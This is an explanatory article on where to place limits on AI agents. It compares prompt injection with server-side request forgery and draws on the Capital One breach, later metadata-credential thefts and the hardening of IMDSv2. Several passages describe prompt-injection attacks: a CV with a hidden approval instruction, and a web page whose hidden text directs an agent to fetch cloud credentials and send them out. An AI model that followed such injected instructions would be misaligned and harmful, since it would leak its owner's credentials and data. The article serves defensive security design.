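# Where to enforce limits on AI agents: the model, the harness or the environment

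## What are the model, the harness and the environment, and what is server-side request forgery?

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop and takes actions through tools, such as a shell (a command line for controlling a computer), a browser or a database connection. A chatbot returns text for a person to use as they choose, whereas an agent can act on its output directly. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the maker of the Claude models, describes an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. It reads the amount and vendor from each photo, submits the claim through the company's expense system, and changes its plan if the system flags a hotel bill as too high. If it misreads a receipt, the wrong figure ends up in the accounts.

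Engineers can limit an agent's actions in three places. They can train or instruct the model to refuse. They can write checks into the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its requests. Or they can restrict the environment, meaning the machines, networks, credentials and services that those requests can reach.

Cloud security has dealt for longer with a related problem, server-side request forgery (SSRF). This flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests the outsider could not send directly, and it played a part in the 2019 Capital One breach. As with AI agents, someone without access steers a program that has it, and defenders have to decide where to put the limit.

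### One tool call, there and back

A language model produces text and nothing else. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, puts it. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of the inputs each one takes. If the model needs a web page, the call then goes like this:

1. The model writes a structured request that names the fetch tool and gives an address, and stops.
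2. The harness reads the request, applies whatever checks the developer wrote, and runs the fetch.
3. The request crosses the network, if the network lets it through, and a web server returns the page.
4. The harness adds the page's text to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model, which asks for another tool or writes its answer.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for agents in office settings, describes the same loop formally. The system is S = (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment. At turn t the environment is in state s<sub>t</sub>. The harness builds an observation o<sub>t</sub> from that state and the history so far. The model returns text and, optionally, an action request a<sub>t</sub>. The harness checks a<sub>t</sub> and executes it if the rules permit, which may move the environment to s<sub>t+1</sub>. The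 model can therefore affect the environment only through action requests that the harness executes. This means the same model can carry quite different risks in different harnesses. For example, it can use a file-writing tool to corrupt a file only if the harness provides one.

Different parts of the harness can run in different places. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" for the program that coordinates the user, the model and the tools in OpenAI's coding agent, and a developer can run such a program on a laptop. Some of Anthropic's tools, including web search and web fetch, run on Anthropic's servers. Several searches may happen there before the developer's program receives anything, so a check in the developer's code would come too late to stop them.

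### Deciding which layer a control belongs to

There is no agreed boundary between the model, the harness and the environment. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, separates the harness from the environment but defines the harness broadly, to include the assembly of the system prompt, permission rules, the scope of credentials and the choice of sandbox (an isolated place to run code). *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for all the infrastructure outside the model, including network isolation, which leaves only two layers. Anthropic's own posts also differ from each other. Its policy post puts the agent's instructions in the harness, while a later engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*, lists system prompts among the defences of the model.

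These schemes serve different purposes. When deciding where to put a limit, it helps to classify controls by what makes them fail. A control belongs to the model layer if it depends on the model choosing well. It belongs to the harness if it survives a bad choice by the model but not a bug, a wrong setting or a mistaken approval in the harness. It belongs to the environment if it holds even when both the model and the harness fail.

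| Control | Holds if the model chooses wrongly? | Holds if the harness does too? | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training; system prompt | No | No | Model |
| Harness code that blocks a tool call | Yes | No | Harness |
| Approval by a person or a second model | Yes, if the reviewer judges correctly | No | Harness |
| Sandbox that the harness can lift | Yes | No | Harness |
| Sandbox that the harness cannot lift | Yes | Yes | Environment |
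| Network proxy on the only route out | Yes | Yes | Environment |
| Permissions of a credential | Yes | Yes | Environment |

The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the harness places ahead of the conversation. Rules in the prompt work only as far as the model follows them, so they are not harness controls, although it is reasonable to group the prompt with the harness that delivers it. Anthropic's example of a harness at work is an instruction never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. That instruction is a harness control only if the developer writes it into the code that submits expenses, where it holds even when the model ignores it.

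By the test above, a second model that reviews tool calls belongs to the harness, because the harness enforces its verdict and can block a command even when the working model makes a terrible choice. Anthropic instead groups classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe) with the model, because both are probabilistic and shape only what an agent tends to do. That grouping makes sense if the worry is that a control will sometimes misjudge. A reviewing model is a weaker harness control than a fixed rule, since text that misleads one model may well mislead another.

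"Sandbox" covers two arrangements. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides command by command whether to apply it. Anthropic acknowledges that persuasive injected text or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox. The original design of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, put the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and left no outside process with the authority to grant an exception. Only the Cowork design passes the whole test. Similarly, Bisconti and colleagues assign limits on files to the harness, which is right when the harness itself compares a path with a list, but the limit is environmental when the operating system refuses the access.

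Credentials are part of the environment because the service that accepts a key controls what the key gives access to. For example, a read-only database login cannot be used to delete a table, even if the harness is badly written. A network proxy, which relays traffic, is part of the environment only if the agent cannot bypass it and the harness cannot reconfigure it.

### Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy

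Many web applications fetch things for their users. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, from a reference site for web developers, describes an application that loads an image from any address the user supplies. The application's server can reach the company's internal network, so an outsider can supply the address of an internal page and the server will fetch it. A firewall between the company and the internet does not stop this, because the server's request comes from inside the firewall. OWASP's *Server Side Request Forgery*, from a foundation that documents web vulnerabilities, lists internal databases and the metadata of cloud machines among the possible targets.

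A metadata service is an address, reachable from inside a cloud machine, that tells its software about the machine and hands out temporary credentials. It exists for a good reason. As AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains, it spared customers of Amazon's cloud from copying secret keys onto each machine: software asks the local address and receives short-lived keys for whatever role, meaning set of permissions, the owner gave the machine. Only software on the machine can reach that address, and the original version, IMDSv1, took being there as sufficient proof of authority. SSRF defeats that reasoning, since the forged request really does come from software on the machine. (The hardened version, IMDSv2, also requires a session token.)

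The general pattern is older than the cloud. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were also there. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

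Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but no way to state which one it was using. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. Refusing files in other directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to write there. Refusing the compiler's own directory was difficult because the directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and someone might have a legitimate reason to write to it. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files there unprotected. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare which authority it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user who can hand over only capabilities cannot direct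 the compiler to a file that the user has no right to write to.

SSRF is the same confused deputy problem on a network. The server is the deputy, the address takes the place of the file name, and the server's position inside the network takes the place of the licence. MITRE, a US nonprofit, keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry on confused deputies, reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-441 Detail* (2006), says the fault occurs when a program forwards a request without preserving who first made it, and so appears to be the source.

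Part of the damage at Tymshare came from too broad a licence, which let the compiler write to a whole directory when it needed to write to only one file, the statistics file. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) had already described the principle of least privilege, under which each program and each user gets only the access the job requires. This "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". People now call the most damage a failure could do with the access available its blast radius, and least privilege reduces it. A narrower licence would have saved the bills, but the compiler would have been just as confused, because a user could still have named the statistics file and made the compiler destroy it.

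Two of their other principles matter for agents. The first is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, as an allowlist does by refusing everything not listed. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. The second is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. A harness that checks each fetch but also offers an unrestricted shell breaks this rule, because code run from the shell can make its own requests.

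### Why an agent is also a deputy

An agent acts with its user's authority and often with credentials of its own, and much of what it reads comes from strangers. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it to redirect what the agent does. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow the instruction.

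Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent it by passing the user's text in a separate slot that the database never treats as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and predicts what comes next. Programmers could at least give Hardy's compiler a way to declare its authority. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

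That is a prediction, and researchers are actively working on the problem. The design advice is sound even if the prediction proves too pessimistic. Developers should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker can use the agent's tools directly, and should limit those tools with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the access its owner would give a stranger.

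At least one vulnerability has been both SSRF and prompt injection. *CWE-918 Details*, CVE Find's copy of MITRE's SSRF entry, cites a 2023 vulnerability in a framework for building applications on language models. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the service retrieve data from an arbitrary address.

### A web page with instructions in it

Suppose a company runs an agent on a cloud machine, with a single tool that fetches web addresses, and an employee asks it to summarize a page. The page contains instructions, hidden from human readers, to fetch the metadata service's internal address and send the reply, which contains credentials, to an outside site. The agent would need two more tool calls to do this, one to the metadata service and one to the outside site. Blocking either call keeps the credentials from the attacker.

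The model could decline, but only if it recognises that the instruction came from the page and not from the employee, and that summarising a page never requires visiting an internal address. Having both the employee's request and the page in its context helps, but the text it has to judge also influences its judgement.

The harness could allow only the address the employee typed. That would fully solve this case, but it would be useless for an agent that has to follow links. A looser rule would refuse all internal addresses, but the harness would then have to check where each request ends up, because a public address can redirect to a private one. The list of examples in CVE Find's copy includes a 2024 flaw of this kind in the fetching code of a framework for language-model applications. The harness could also ask the employee, or a second model, whether the call fits the task. The reviewer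 would then need to know what the task was and what the address is, and an employee who wanted a summary may not know what a metadata service does.

If the fetch tool runs on the model provider's servers, a request to a machine's local address would start from the provider's machine, and the provider's credentials would need protecting.

The environment could block the route from the agent to the metadata service, or leave nothing there worth stealing. A machine that only summarises public pages needs no role, and AWS lets owners switch the metadata service off. These limits require no information about the page, the employee or the model's reasons. But the owner has to work out beforehand what the job requires, which is difficult for the outward call. Egress control limits the outside destinations a machine may send data to. It works well for an agent that needs five known sites, though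 Anthropic warns that approving a domain also approves every function an attacker can reach through it. An agent that summarises any page on the web must be able to contact any site, including the attacker's, and a request can carry data out. The owner's best chance with this agent is therefore to stop the inward call.

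## What went wrong at Capital One and in later metadata thefts?

In March 2019 an outsider got a server at Capital One, a large US bank and card issuer, to return its own cloud credentials, then used them to copy personal data about roughly 106 million people. Like the page-summarising agent, the server had access and acted on a stranger's request.

### The breach

Much of the public record comes from the criminal case. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), FBI agent Joel Martini described what the bank had found in its logs. He did not name the cloud provider, but Amazon confirmed it was Amazon Web Services, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's cloud was at the heart of the big Capital One hack*.

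Capital One ran a web application firewall (WAF), a program that filters a website's incoming traffic. An error in its configuration let commands from outside reach a server and run there. The intruder used this to obtain credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". Those credentials let the intruder list more than 700 of the bank's buckets, which are storage folders in Amazon's cloud, and copy data from the ones the role had permission to read.

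Martini did not mention the metadata service either. We can fairly safely infer that the credentials came from it, since a role's keys normally do. On the usual account, the firewall relayed the intruder's requests to that service, which makes this a case of server-side request forgery (SSRF).

The main dates in 2019 were:

- **12 March:** Someone using a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's address, tried to reach the bank's data.
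- **22 March:** Someone using the role's credentials listed the buckets several times and copied files, including credit card applications. The bank dates the access to 22 and 23 March.
- **21 April:** The intruder listed the buckets again. A file with this date, containing the commands and the list of buckets, was later found on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- **26 and 27 June:** A user called "erratic" discussed the files in a Slack channel.
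- **17 July:** A stranger who had seen the GitHub file emailed the address that Capital One keeps for reports of vulnerabilities.
- **19 July:** The bank confirmed the intrusion.
- **29 July:** The FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, and the bank announced the breach.

Capital One (2019) reported that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, which included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported incomes. The intruder also got about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that the stolen data came to nearly 30 gigabytes. The bank expected the incident to cost it $100 million to $150 million that year.

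### Which controls failed?

The intruder had to get past four controls to cause a loss on this scale. The right-hand column gives a judgement about what would have happened if each control alone had been better.

| Control | State in March 2019 | Effect of fixing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall configuration | Misconfigured | Prevents this intrusion |
| Metadata service | Working as designed | Probably prevents the credential theft |
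| Role permissions | Misconfigured: too broad | Reduces the loss, perhaps to very little |
| Monitoring | Logging worked; an effective response was absent | Reduces the loss at best |

Capital One described only the firewall misconfiguration as the vulnerability, and fixed it immediately. A correct configuration would have kept this intruder out, but it would not have protected against the next flaw in another program on another machine. The error was also evidently easy to make. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), prosecutors alleged that Thompson built scanners to find Amazon customers with misconfigured firewalls and copied data from more than 30 organisations, including a state agency, a public research university and a company that sells protection against data threats. Prosecutors also alleged that she used some victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency, so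 even a role with no access to valuable data could have been used to harm the server's owner.

Capital One argued that this type of vulnerability "is not specific to the cloud". That is true of the firewall error, which a company could also make in its own building. But a server there does not usually have a standard local address that returns keys to any software that requests them.

**Metadata service.** IMDSv1 answered any request that came from the machine, as Amazon had designed it to. Capital One could not have required session tokens, because Amazon did not introduce them until it released IMDSv2 in November 2019.

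Whether requiring a token would have stopped the theft depends on how much control the intruder had. It probably would have if the firewall merely relayed simple requests. It would not have helped if the intruder could run any program on the server, because that program could have requested a token itself. Martini's description of commands that could "reach and be executed by" the server fits either case. The usual account of the theft as SSRF fits the first case better, which is why the table has "probably".

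The logs contain good evidence that the firewall's role was too broad. According to the bank, the role did not normally list buckets. Between 1 January and 20 July 2019, it accessed one of the stolen files only once, on the day of the theft, so only the intruder used the permission for that file during that period.

With a narrower role, the intruder would still have had working credentials but could not have used them to read card applications. As at Tymshare, narrower permissions would have limited the damage without fixing the confused deputy problem, but most of the harm at Capital One came from how much the role could access.

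Encryption did not make up for the broad role. Capital One encrypted its data as standard, but the intruder's access "also enabled the decrypting of data". This kind of encryption protects data on a stolen disk but does little against someone whose credentials let them read the decrypted contents. Tokenization, which replaces a sensitive value with a generated substitute, worked better. The bank used a separate method and separate keys for it, and the tokenized fields stayed protected. More than 99% of Social Security numbers were safe, and the 140,000 that leaked had presumably not been tokenized.

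Capital One's logs had recorded the attempt on 12 March, the bucket listings and the copying. Some of the commands came from Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates, and there was probably no good reason for a firewall's credentials to be used from there. Yet the bank learned of the theft from a stranger's email, 117 days after the main copying began. It then needed only two days to confirm what had happened, so it already had the information it needed to detect the theft.

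The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found wider problems of the same kind. Its *Consent Order* (2020), which accompanied an $80 million penalty, lists weaknesses in network security, controls against data loss and the handling of alerts. It also faults internal audit for missing numerous gaps. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings, and the order does not link any particular alert to the intrusion.

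Better monitoring alone would probably not have prevented the loss. The intruder listed the buckets and copied data on or about the same day, so staff would have had hours at most to react, unless they had followed up on the attempt ten days earlier. Restricting the role's credentials to the bank's own network would have been more useful, because it would have blocked the commands from Tor and the VPN instead of just recording them.

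### UNC2903 and an unpatched database tool

The same kind of theft still worked two years later, although by then Amazon's customers had a better metadata service available. *Old Services, New Tricks*, by Schondorfer, Zaveri and colleagues at the security firm Mandiant (2022), describes a group the firm tracks as UNC2903. The group looked for websites running old versions of Adminer, a web-based tool for managing databases that had an SSRF flaw. The flaw became public in February 2021, along with code demonstrating it, and UNC2903 was exploiting it by June.

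The group seems to have chosen its victims with little care. Mandiant saw the group's infrastructure scanning more than 2,100 internet addresses in late June 2021. In one intrusion, the attackers reached the metadata service three hours and 15 minutes after their first access. They took temporary keys to Amazon storage and used them to steal data from at least one victim. Mandiant saw no attempt to sell the data or demand a ransom, and does not know what the group wanted.

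The owners had not updated Adminer, and their machines still accepted requests under IMDSv1, which requires no token. They had been able to require one for a year and a half, an option that did not exist at the time of the Capital One breach.

In a test relevant to the Capital One case, Schondorfer and colleagues at Mandiant set up a machine with the vulnerable version of Adminer and required IMDSv2. The attack no longer produced credentials, even though the flaw was still there. This shows that an owner can prevent credential theft without fixing the application bug, but the test covered only one flaw on one machine. A flaw that gives an attacker more control over the request could have a different result.

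Monitoring did much less well. In Mandiant's simulation, GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, raised its alert only after the data had been taken. The web server's log recorded the successful attack as a redirect or an error, so an investigator could easily have missed it. These results support the table's low rating for monitoring. Mandiant therefore recommends much more than alerts: switching off the metadata service where nothing needs it, narrowing each role's access to storage, restricting the use of role credentials from the public internet, and limiting the server's outbound traffic.

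### MLflow in August 2026

MLflow is an open-source platform for managing machine-learning models and deploying AI agents. Its webhooks are designed to send automatic messages to a web address that the user chooses, and server-side request forgery (SSRF) relies on this kind of control over where a server sends requests.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes an earlier flaw in which MLflow did not check the webhook address at all. Later versions checked the original address but not the redirects they followed from it, according to MITRE's official record of the new flaw, CVE-2026-64849 (2026). An outsider could therefore still reach internal services, including a metadata service, and read the reply. Version 3.15.0 fixed the new flaw.

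MLflow's server also required no authentication by default, so it accepted these requests from anyone who could connect to it. The security firm Rapid7 points out that the flaw does not bypass a login. Servers with MLflow's built-in authentication turned on were therefore exposed only to people with valid credentials.

SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* quotes watchTowr, a firm that monitors attacks, as saying that attackers were extracting cloud credentials and secrets. The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. In Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), a watchTowr researcher spoke of attempts to extract credentials and attributed the finding to honeypots, decoy systems that defenders put online to attract attacks. Neither article names a victim or gives an amount of stolen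 data. The attacks were real, and serious enough for the US cybersecurity agency CISA to give federal agencies two weeks to patch, but no loss like Capital One's is known yet.

The reports also do not state which version of the metadata service the targeted machines used, so it is unclear whether requiring a token would have helped. Role permissions would certainly have mattered. An engineer at the security firm ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that the damage depends on what the stolen identity is allowed to do, and that one with too many permissions could expose storage, secrets and other systems.

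### New flaws, old conditions

The flaws in these cases have little in common as pieces of software. Capital One had a badly configured firewall, UNC2903 used an old database tool, and MLflow had an address check that did not follow the request to its destination. Other examples are easy to find:

- In 2025 F5 Labs found a campaign against SSRF flaws in websites on Amazon machines, with credentials again exposed through IMDSv1, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Exploit SSRF Bug in EC2-Hosted Sites to Steal AWS Credentials*.
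- In April 2026 attackers exploited an SSRF flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models. BeyondMachines' *LMDeploy AI Inference Engine Exploited Hours After SSRF Disclosure* describes a function for AI models that process images, which would fetch any address an outsider supplied.
- In February 2026 CISA (2026) added an SSRF flaw in GitLab's code-hosting software to its list of flaws under active exploitation. The flaw dated from 2021.

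Patching is still worth doing, and in each of these cases a timely fix would have kept the attacker out. But patching in time is hard. Attackers were using the LMDeploy flaw within hours of its disclosure and the MLflow flaw within hours of it receiving a catalogue number, while many owners take months or years to update.

The conditions that turn such a flaw into a theft of cloud data change much less. The vulnerable program can reach a metadata service, the service returns credentials even when the request is forged, the role behind those credentials can read valuable data, and the credentials work from anywhere. An owner can change any of these conditions without knowing which application will fail next, which is a good reason to put limits in the environment as well as in the application.

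These few incidents show which weaknesses were enough for a theft, but not how often each control works. Breaches become public when defences fail, and there is no matching record of the forged requests that applications rejected or of the stolen credentials that gave access to nothing.

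## How did cloud providers harden the metadata service, and how well has it worked?

Amazon released a hardened metadata service, IMDSv2, in November 2019, eight months after the theft at Capital One. It stops most forged requests from obtaining credentials, even if the application is still vulnerable. But it protects a machine only if the owner has switched off the old version. By 2025, owners had done that on only about half of the machines in surveys by Datadog, a cloud monitoring company.

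### What Amazon changed

Under IMDSv1, a program sends one plain request to the metadata address and gets an answer. Under IMDSv2, the program must first open a session by sending a PUT request, a type of web request normally used to upload something. The service replies with a secret token, which the program attaches to each later request. A session can last up to six hours, and the token works only on the machine where the session began. Current versions of Amazon's software libraries handle these steps automatically, so programmers rarely have to think about them.

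AWS aimed the design at four mistakes that can expose the metadata service to outsiders:

| Mistake | Protection in IMDSv2 |
|---|---|
| A web application firewall relays outsiders' requests to internal addresses | A session must start with a PUT request, which such firewalls rarely relay |
| A reverse proxy, which passes visitors' requests to the servers behind it, does the same | The service gives no token to a request with the header that proxies usually add |
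| An application has an SSRF flaw | The attacker needs both the PUT request and the token |
| A machine forwards network traffic that it should keep to itself | The reply with the token cannot travel beyond the machine |

The first mistake matches the usual account of the Capital One breach.

Firewalls and proxies need different protections because they treat headers differently. A header is a labelled line of information sent with a web request. Proxies normally add one that gives the original caller's address, which a confused deputy usually lacks. If that header is present, the request started somewhere else, so IMDSv2 refuses to issue a token. Many firewalls add no such header because they pass requests on unchanged, so that websites behind them work without modification. For those firewalls, AWS relied on the PUT request.

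The last protection uses a counter that every network packet carries. Each device that forwards a packet reduces the counter by one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. The counter often starts at 64, but AWS set it to 1 for the reply that contains the token. Software on the machine receives the reply before any subtraction happens, but if the machine tries to forward the reply to someone outside, the counter reaches zero and the machine discards the packet.

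This limit has since become looser. Many machines now run containers (isolated software packages that share a machine), and a reply may need an extra hop to reach them. AWS tells owners to set the limit to 2 on machines that host containers. The limit also defaults to 2 on any machine started from an image (the template for a new machine) marked as requiring IMDSv2. The higher limit is reasonable for owners whose containers need credentials, but it also helps an attacker who has taken over a container.

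AWS based the design on its own analysis of firewall products and real SSRF flaws. It reported that requiring a PUT request and a token protects against the "vast majority" of those flaws but gave no counts, so it is hard to know how many remain dangerous.

### Why a token instead of a fixed header?

Google and Microsoft had chosen a simpler protection. Their metadata services required a header that is the same on every machine and appears in the public documentation. This requirement works because many SSRF flaws let an outsider choose the address of a request but not add a header.

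AWS found that many other flaws let the attacker set headers, because they stem from how the application handles headers. A fixed header gives no protection against those flaws. AWS concluded that a PUT request followed by a secret token is always more effective than a fixed header alone.

Any flaw that defeats IMDSv2 would also have defeated a fixed header, because an attacker must be able to set a header to use the token. The attacker must also control the HTTP method of the first request, read the reply, and copy the token into a second request. Some flaws allow all of this, but fewer than allow setting a header.

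The fixed header did have a practical advantage, because Google made it compulsory. Aqua Security's *Legacy metadata endpoints enabled* explains that Google's two older metadata endpoints did not require the header. Google declared them obsolete on 30 September 2019 and shut them down exactly a year later, according to Google Cloud's *v0.1 and v1beta1 metadata server endpoints deprecation*. Customers who had not updated their software by then lost access.

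Amazon left both versions of its metadata service on by default. A machine that accepts both is no safer than one that accepts only IMDSv1, because the attacker can choose the older version. So in September 2022 a forged request with no header would have failed on Google's cloud, but the metadata service would have accepted it on about 93% of the Amazon machines Datadog examined. Although Amazon had the better mechanism, for several years Google's customers were probably better protected against the simplest attacks.

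### Has IMDSv2 stopped a real theft?

Failed thefts rarely become public, but *IMDS Abused*, a post by the cloud security firm Wiz, documents one. Wiz looked for programs that were contacting a metadata service for no obvious reason. One was Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. It requested sensitive metadata in fewer than 2% of the cloud environments where Wiz saw it.

An attacker submitted documents to a web service that used the document converter Pandoc, and the documents made Pandoc send requests to the metadata service. The web service's developers had not turned on the options that Pandoc's documentation recommends for untrusted documents. But every request failed because the machine required IMDSv2 and the requests lacked the token it needs. Wiz thinks the attack would probably have exposed credentials under IMDSv1.

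The Pandoc attack is good evidence for IMDSv2 because the attacker was real and the application's own defences had failed. Wiz describes the flaw as previously unknown in the affected web service, so its owner could hardly have relied on a timely patch. Mandiant's test with the old database tool Adminer gave the same result for a different flaw. However, these are only two flaws, and the Pandoc attacker could still reach other internal servers because IMDSv2 protects only the metadata service.

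Wiz also found an attack on a machine in Google's cloud through an SSRF flaw in the database ClickHouse. The damage was small because the machine's credentials had few privileges, which Wiz attributes to luck rather than design. It is still a useful example of least privilege limiting damage.

### How many machines require it?

Datadog has published the main figures on adoption:

| Survey year | Machines that require IMDSv2 |
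|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | About half |

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) reported that 93% of machines did not enforce IMDSv2 and that 95% of organisations using Amazon's virtual machines had at least one such machine. The 2023 figure comes from Datadog Security Labs, and the 2024 figure from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024). In 2025, one in two machines enforced IMDSv2, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). The November 2026 edition has no figure, so it is unclear whether the rise has continued.

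All of these machines belong to Datadog's customers. The company acknowledged this bias in 2022 but argued that its customers were varied enough to represent Amazon's users in general. They may not be, since organisations that pay for monitoring probably take more care than those that don't. The sample also changed, from just over 600 organisations that used Datadog's cloud security product in 2022 to thousands in 2024, including customers who used only its other monitoring products. The trend is clearly upward, but the exact size of each year's rise is less certain.

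The requirement also varied widely between organisations. In 2024, 22% required IMDSv2 on none of their machines and 23% on all of them. The average organisation required it on 47% of its machines, but it was required on only 32% of all machines, so organisations with many machines tended to require it on a smaller share of them, perhaps because a large collection of old software is harder to check.

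### From an option to a default

Datadog blamed the low figure in 2022 on Amazon's defaults. Unless an owner changed a setting, each new machine accepted both versions. Amazon changed this gradually, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) and a history on christophetd.fr, a cloud security researcher's blog:

- **November 2019:** AWS released IMDSv2 and left IMDSv1 on.
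- **February 2020:** AWS began checking that new products in its marketplace supported IMDSv2.
- **October 2022:** Owners of machine images could mark an image so that machines started from it would require IMDSv2 by default.
- **March 2023:** AWS released Amazon Linux 2023, an operating system whose images had this setting turned on.
- **November 2023:** The "Quick Start" option in Amazon's web console began to create machines that accept only IMDSv2.
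- **March 2024:** Customers could make IMDSv2 the default for all new machines in an account, one region at a time.
- **Mid-2024:** AWS planned for newly released types of machine to use only IMDSv2 by default.

Even the later defaults left a lot of room for exceptions. As of March 2024, a setting on an individual machine overrode the default for the region, which overrode the setting on the image. If nobody had set any of the three, the machine accepted both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2. Owners could also turn IMDSv1 back on, including on the new machine types. In 2025 Tafani-Dereeper still warned that new machines often allowed both versions.

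AWS has since added a stricter control. Its current guide, *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, describes an account-wide requirement that prevents new machines from starting if they would accept IMDSv1. It also prevents anyone from turning IMDSv1 back on for a machine where it is off. But machines that already accept IMDSv1 continue to do so.

That exception explains much of the difference between new and old machines. In 2024, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks required IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. The account-wide default from March 2024 also applied only to new launches (AWS, 2024). Many cloud machines last only days or weeks, and their replacements pick up the new defaults, but a server that has run for years keeps its old settings unless someone changes them.

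The owner of an old machine can switch off IMDSv1 by changing one setting, which takes effect immediately and needs no restart. It is harder to know whether anything will break, because any program that still uses IMDSv1 will lose access to its credentials. AWS staff quoted by InfoQ (2023) said that "your software must support IMDSv2 before you can disable IMDSv1." Amazon provides a count of the requests that arrive without a token and a tool that identifies the programs sending them. Once the count stays at zero, the owner can make the change.

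Datadog found in 2024 that 70% of machines had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks, although only 32% required it. So more than a third of all machines could apparently have required it with no other change. A two-week window would miss a program that runs once a month, but the result suggests that old software was not the main obstacle. Most of these machines' owners had probably just never changed the setting, which makes the default very important.

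Owners who cannot yet move every program to IMDSv2 can protect their most sensitive data first. Amazon marks each set of credentials with the version of the metadata service that issued it. Once the programs that need a storage bucket have moved to IMDSv2, the owner can set that bucket to refuse credentials from IMDSv1. A thief could still obtain credentials through IMDSv1 but could not use them to open the bucket.

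### Code that is already on the machine

Any software on the machine can get an IMDSv2 token, so IMDSv2 was never meant to stop an attacker who can run programs there. The token shows that the requester can complete a two-step exchange from inside the machine, but not which program is asking or on whose behalf.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages that developers include in their own programs. The malware looks for credentials in several places, including the metadata service. Datadog also found that 60% of organisations were running package versions less than 24 hours old, which leaves little time for anyone to discover that a release is malicious.

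Containers create a similar problem on a smaller scale. In Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers across many machines, an attacker in one container could by default take the whole machine's credentials from the metadata service. Datadog found in 2024 that in 10% of clusters on Amazon's managed version, those credentials carried dangerous permissions, such as full administrator access or the ability to read every storage bucket.

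Microsoft has tried to identify the program behind each request. Shaik (2025), in *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*, announced that the feature was generally available on Microsoft's Azure cloud in November 2025. A metadata service cannot see inside a machine to find out which program sent a request, so Microsoft puts a small agent there (an ordinary helper program, with no AI model). It works as follows:

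1. A program on the machine sends a request to the metadata service.
2. The helper intercepts the request and asks the operating system which program sent it.
3. The helper compares that program with an allowlist.
4. If the program is on the list, the helper signs the request with a secret key.
5. The metadata service answers only requests with a valid signature.

Owners could already use a firewall rule inside the machine to block some programs from reaching the metadata service, but if that rule fails or someone removes it, those programs can reach the service. With Microsoft's protocol, a request that bypasses the helper has no signature, so the service rejects it. Saltzer and Schroeder described this advantage of allowlists, which is that a failure blocks access instead of granting it.

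The protection depends on the owner listing which programs may use the metadata service, because Microsoft initially leaves it open to all users of the machine. Microsoft recommends recording which programs contact the service, building the list from that record, and only then enforcing it. The feature is also opt-in, because nearly every Azure machine uses the metadata service and Microsoft did not want to impose one policy on such varied software. Amazon had similar reasons for leaving IMDSv1 on, and Microsoft may well see similarly slow adoption.

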